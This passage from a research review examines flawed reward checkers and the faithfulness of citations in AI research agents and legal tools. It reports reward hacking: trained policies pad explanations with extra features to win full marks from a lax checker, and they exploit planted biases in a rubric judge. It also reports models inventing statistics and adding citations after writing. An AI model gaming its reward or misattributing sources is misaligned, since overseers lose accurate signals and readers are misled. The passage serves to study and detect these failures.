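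The checker that tested only whether the cited features were sufficient could rank a worse explanation above a better one, and the model could exploit this. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites only two of them has a true score of 0.80. One that cites eight features, including all three, has a true score of 0.55, but this checker gives it full marks and the shorter one less. The trained models ended up citing about eight features on average. The checker that tested only the decision passed nearly every answer, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

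Arunkumar and colleagues approximate the damage as β × s × u, where s is the rate of ranking errors and u is the share of steps at which the rewards within a group differ. The factor β was 1.81 for checkers that tend to overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that tend to underrate them. In a second implementation, the overrating checkers again did more damage per ranking error, but the values of β were different. The checker that ignored padding lowered the true score in all ten of the new runs, clearly in seven. The drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the earlier runs.

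The LLM judge's good result is encouraging but narrow. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, not decide whether a claim was true or an answer was good. An exact program then checked whether those features were the right ones. The result also comes from a single run of 150 steps, while the hack that Huang and colleagues saw appeared after about 450. The result therefore does not conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, which came from judges with a broader task and a policy trained for longer.

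### Flaws that training cannot exploit

A checker can also accept wrong answers without teaching the policy to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment that trained a policy on MBPP's original, incomplete tests. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed, and wrong programs did not become more likely to pass during the 800 training steps. This is probably because each gap in the tests affected a specific case in one task, so no single strategy would exploit many of them.

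Errors in an answer key are similar, because the policy cannot affect which keys are wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The small loss in the second case is weak evidence that bad keys are harmless, because a Qwen mathematics model has gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, possibly because the benchmark's problems were in its training data. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model.

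A policy may also take a long time to find a flaw it can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for planting biases in a rubric judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that were less closely related to the task. An AI auditor without access to the judge still flagged all six hacked runs.

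Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a checker's ranking errors before training, which requires pairs of answers where one is known to be better. A program can determine which answer is better for access rules, but someone has to decide for medical advice, and the standard they use can change how accurate the checker appears. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong checker would do well if the rubric defined the better answer, but badly if the judges' overall preferences did.

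## Observation of working systems: whether cited sources support the claims

The training experiments mostly used small open models, with rewards that the researchers set themselves. Most people use commercial systems, and outsiders cannot see how developers trained them. But outsiders can still collect the systems' answers and compare them with the cited sources.

### Working links and unsupported claims

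Onweller and colleagues ran their tests for working links, relevance and support on 14 models. Each model acted as a deep research agent, which searches the web repeatedly and then writes a long report with citations. The 130 questions came from two public benchmarks. These eight models show the range of results:

| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
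|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

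For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39% to 77%. At least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page that was on topic but failed the support test. A reward based only on relevance would have given those citations full marks, and a reader who clicked the link and saw the right subject might have accepted them too.

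The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are not possible with 130 questions, but they match 25 and 29 out of 30. If each model answered only 30 questions, OSS-120B's scores come from 12 reports. All these models have newer successors.

### How far the judge lowers the figures

A claim that fails the support test may still be true, because the judge treats contradicted, missing and uncertain claims alike. Onweller and colleagues do not report how many claims fall into each group.

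Some good citations probably fail as well. Because a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it, the judge may test a source against sentences it wasn't meant to support. The judge also tests each citation separately. Suppose a sentence gives a bridge's opening year and its cost, and cites a museum for the year and a newspaper for the cost. The sources together support the sentence, but neither does alone, so both citations fail.

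Long pages may cause further failures. The paper gives no length limit for the support judge, but if that judge has the same limit as the relevance judge, 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words), any fact further down the page counts as missing.

Onweller and colleagues do not report how often the support judge agreed with the people who reviewed its verdicts, but the effect of its mistakes can be roughly estimated. If the judge accepts a fraction p of unsupported claims and rejects a fraction n of supported ones, the true share of supported claims is (reported share − p)/(1 − p − n). With the error rates that the audit by Amatya and colleagues implies for VeriScore (p = 0.07 and n = 0.19), GPT-5.4's share would rise from 48% to 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 77% to 94%. For GPT-5.4's true share to be 90%, the judge would have to reject at least 47% of its supported claims. Ordinary misreading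 is unlikely to cause that many errors, though a page limit and the rule about separate citations could add many more. The published figures are therefore probably too low, but most models would probably still show a large gap between relevance and support.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make for a report. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose:

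| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models were overloaded and mixed up facts from different sources. This is plausible, but the scoring could also produce part of the pattern. A model that has read more pages may combine several of them in one sentence, and the judge then fails each citation that supports only part of that sentence.

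The size of the decline is also uncertain, because the paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage. The two scores in the first row could come from as few as 14 and 5 citations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the main comparison, lower than at any limit in this test, so the questions or settings may have differed. The results are a good reason not to assume that more retrieval makes citations more accurate, but they are weak evidence of how much it reduces accuracy.

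### Tracing an error to its origin

A deep research system often consists of several agents that pass notes to one another. In a typical arrangement, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used the logs of three open-source systems to find where citation errors began. They compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

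| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input does not fully support the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The input supports the sentence, but only through notes that have no citation |
| Uncited output | The notes have citations, but the agent dropped them |
| Insufficient citations | The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all |

For each faulty sentence in the final report, a program tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator's sentence matches its input, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the input and repeats the test. The documents come from the system's own log, so paywalls and changed web pages cannot cause failures. On 20 questions, the results were:

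| System | Sentences needing a citation that their sources support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The orchestrator's 84.7% share of errors in AI-Q is surprising, because it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, while the researcher did so in 70.8%. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the program tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first agent that fails, so when both agents mishandled a sentence, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed.

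Most of AI-Q's errors involved lost or incomplete citations, which a developer might fix without making the model more knowledgeable. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and, in a separate test, replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the sources. With each change, the share of supported sentences rose from about 65% to 70% on 50 questions, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

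TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model in every role, failed differently. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's general measure of quality, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have had little reason to suspect that the citations supported so few of the sentences.

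Language models also carried out these tests. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time, and people agreed with the program's choice of source passages on 75% of the relevant sentences. Errors of that size should not change the broad contrast between AI-Q and TrajectoryKit, but they may account for small differences between agents.

### Citing a source the model did not use

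Even a citation that passes the support test may be a post-rationalization, added to an answer that the model produced from memory. Wallat and colleagues looked for this in 2024 with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters designed to answer from documents. They gave it five Wikipedia passages per question and collected its cited answers. They then ran the test from the Heath Ledger example: they planted a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", in another passage, asked again and counted how often the model cited that passage for the same statement:

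| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Already cited for another statement | 55% |

These rates cover only the cases in which the model repeated its original statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time. When Wallat and colleagues planted a phrase in a relevant passage, the model cited that passage in 57% of cases. They summarize this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement, so the planted passage may sometimes have been cited alongside the original one instead of replacing it.

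Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and required exactly one citation per sentence. They also checked their results against what the model would cite without the planted phrase. If the altered passage was one the model had retrieved but not cited, it would never cite that passage without the phrase, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. The planted phrase therefore caused every switch. The model switched its citation to the altered passage in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages.

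This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The researchers selected these passages for that reason, so the citation rate without the phrase is 100% if any citation of the passage counts. With the phrase, the rate is 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without that comparison. When the researchers counted only citations for the matching sentence, the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

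The model, the prompt and the citation rules all changed between the two tests, so the lower rates in the newer one do not show that models have improved. A switched citation also does not prove post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this was the case. A model can also answer from memory and still pass the test if it keeps its original citation.

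Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the test as a training penalty. During training, a program would plant a phrase and lower the reward if the citation moved, so no person or LLM judge would need to notice anything. This would address a failure that support checks miss, but a policy might learn to evade the penalty. For example, the phrase always appears at the end of a passage, so the policy could learn to ignore the last few words. They have not trained a model this way.

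### Legal research tools

Legal research should suit grounding well, because the tools search curated databases of real cases. In 2024, vendors were advertising "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim by entering 202 questions into three tools between March and May 2024 and scoring the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key point. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete:

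| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over one in six |

GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so the databases appear to help. But Ask Practical Law AI's low rate comes largely from declining to answer or leaving out citations, and nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations.

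Many of the errors would pass a check that the cited source exists. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held. Checking whether the source supports the claim should catch both errors, but it would miss others. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a legal test for abortion laws and cited a real case that also described it, but the Supreme Court had since abandoned the test.

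Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that its database flags as overruled. If they are right, an automatic check left the error in the answer and removed the citation that could have helped readers find it.

Later measurements do not show how far these tools have improved. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three newer legal products on 200 questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and average accuracy scores ranged from 78% to 81%. LLRX concludes that about one answer in five contains errors, but graders could give partial credit, so an average score of 80% does not show how many answers contained errors. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal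 research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from the test. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer.

Evidence from actual legal work is thinner. LLRX describes a randomized trial with 127 law students, in which those who used a tool with retrieval made about as many hallucination errors as those who used no AI. However, beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, though this single case gives no error rate.

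Automatic checkers might catch such errors before a lawyer files the document. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and tested five models on 1,300 legal excerpts with inserted errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 55.0%. If F1 has its usual definition, only about 41% of GPT-5's warnings were correct. A lawyer relying on GPT-5 would have to investigate every warning and would still miss about one error in six. GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, which would make it expensive to use as a reward in training.

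### Reward, retrieval or reading

An unsupported claim can arise because the search missed the right source, because the model misread what it found, or because training had rewarded confident answers. Magesh and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by comparing each hallucinated answer with the list of documents that the tool had retrieved:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
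|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |

An error can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The differences suggest that Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding relevant documents, while Westlaw had more trouble interpreting them. But the tools show only which documents they retrieved, not which passages the model received. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court, Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the excerpt lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it.

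The logs that Hirsch and colleagues used remove that uncertainty because they record what each agent received, but they don't show why a model went beyond its input. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the agents with weaker models hallucinated more, but those agents also had different jobs, and nobody has run the same systems with the models swapped.

To study the effect of training, Khan and Bhuyan gave identical passages to Qwen2.5-7B and to three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two of the agents switched to the planted passage about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, switched slightly more often on all four sets of questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, where it was 3 points. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so rewarding correct answers did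 not greatly improve the agents' citations in this setting. However, the agents normally run their own searches, which the test did not allow.

Even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the agents, unlike the original model, were also trained on search tasks. A proper test would train two copies of the model on the same questions with different rewards, then give both the same sources. Researchers can do this with open models, but only the developer can do it with a commercial model.
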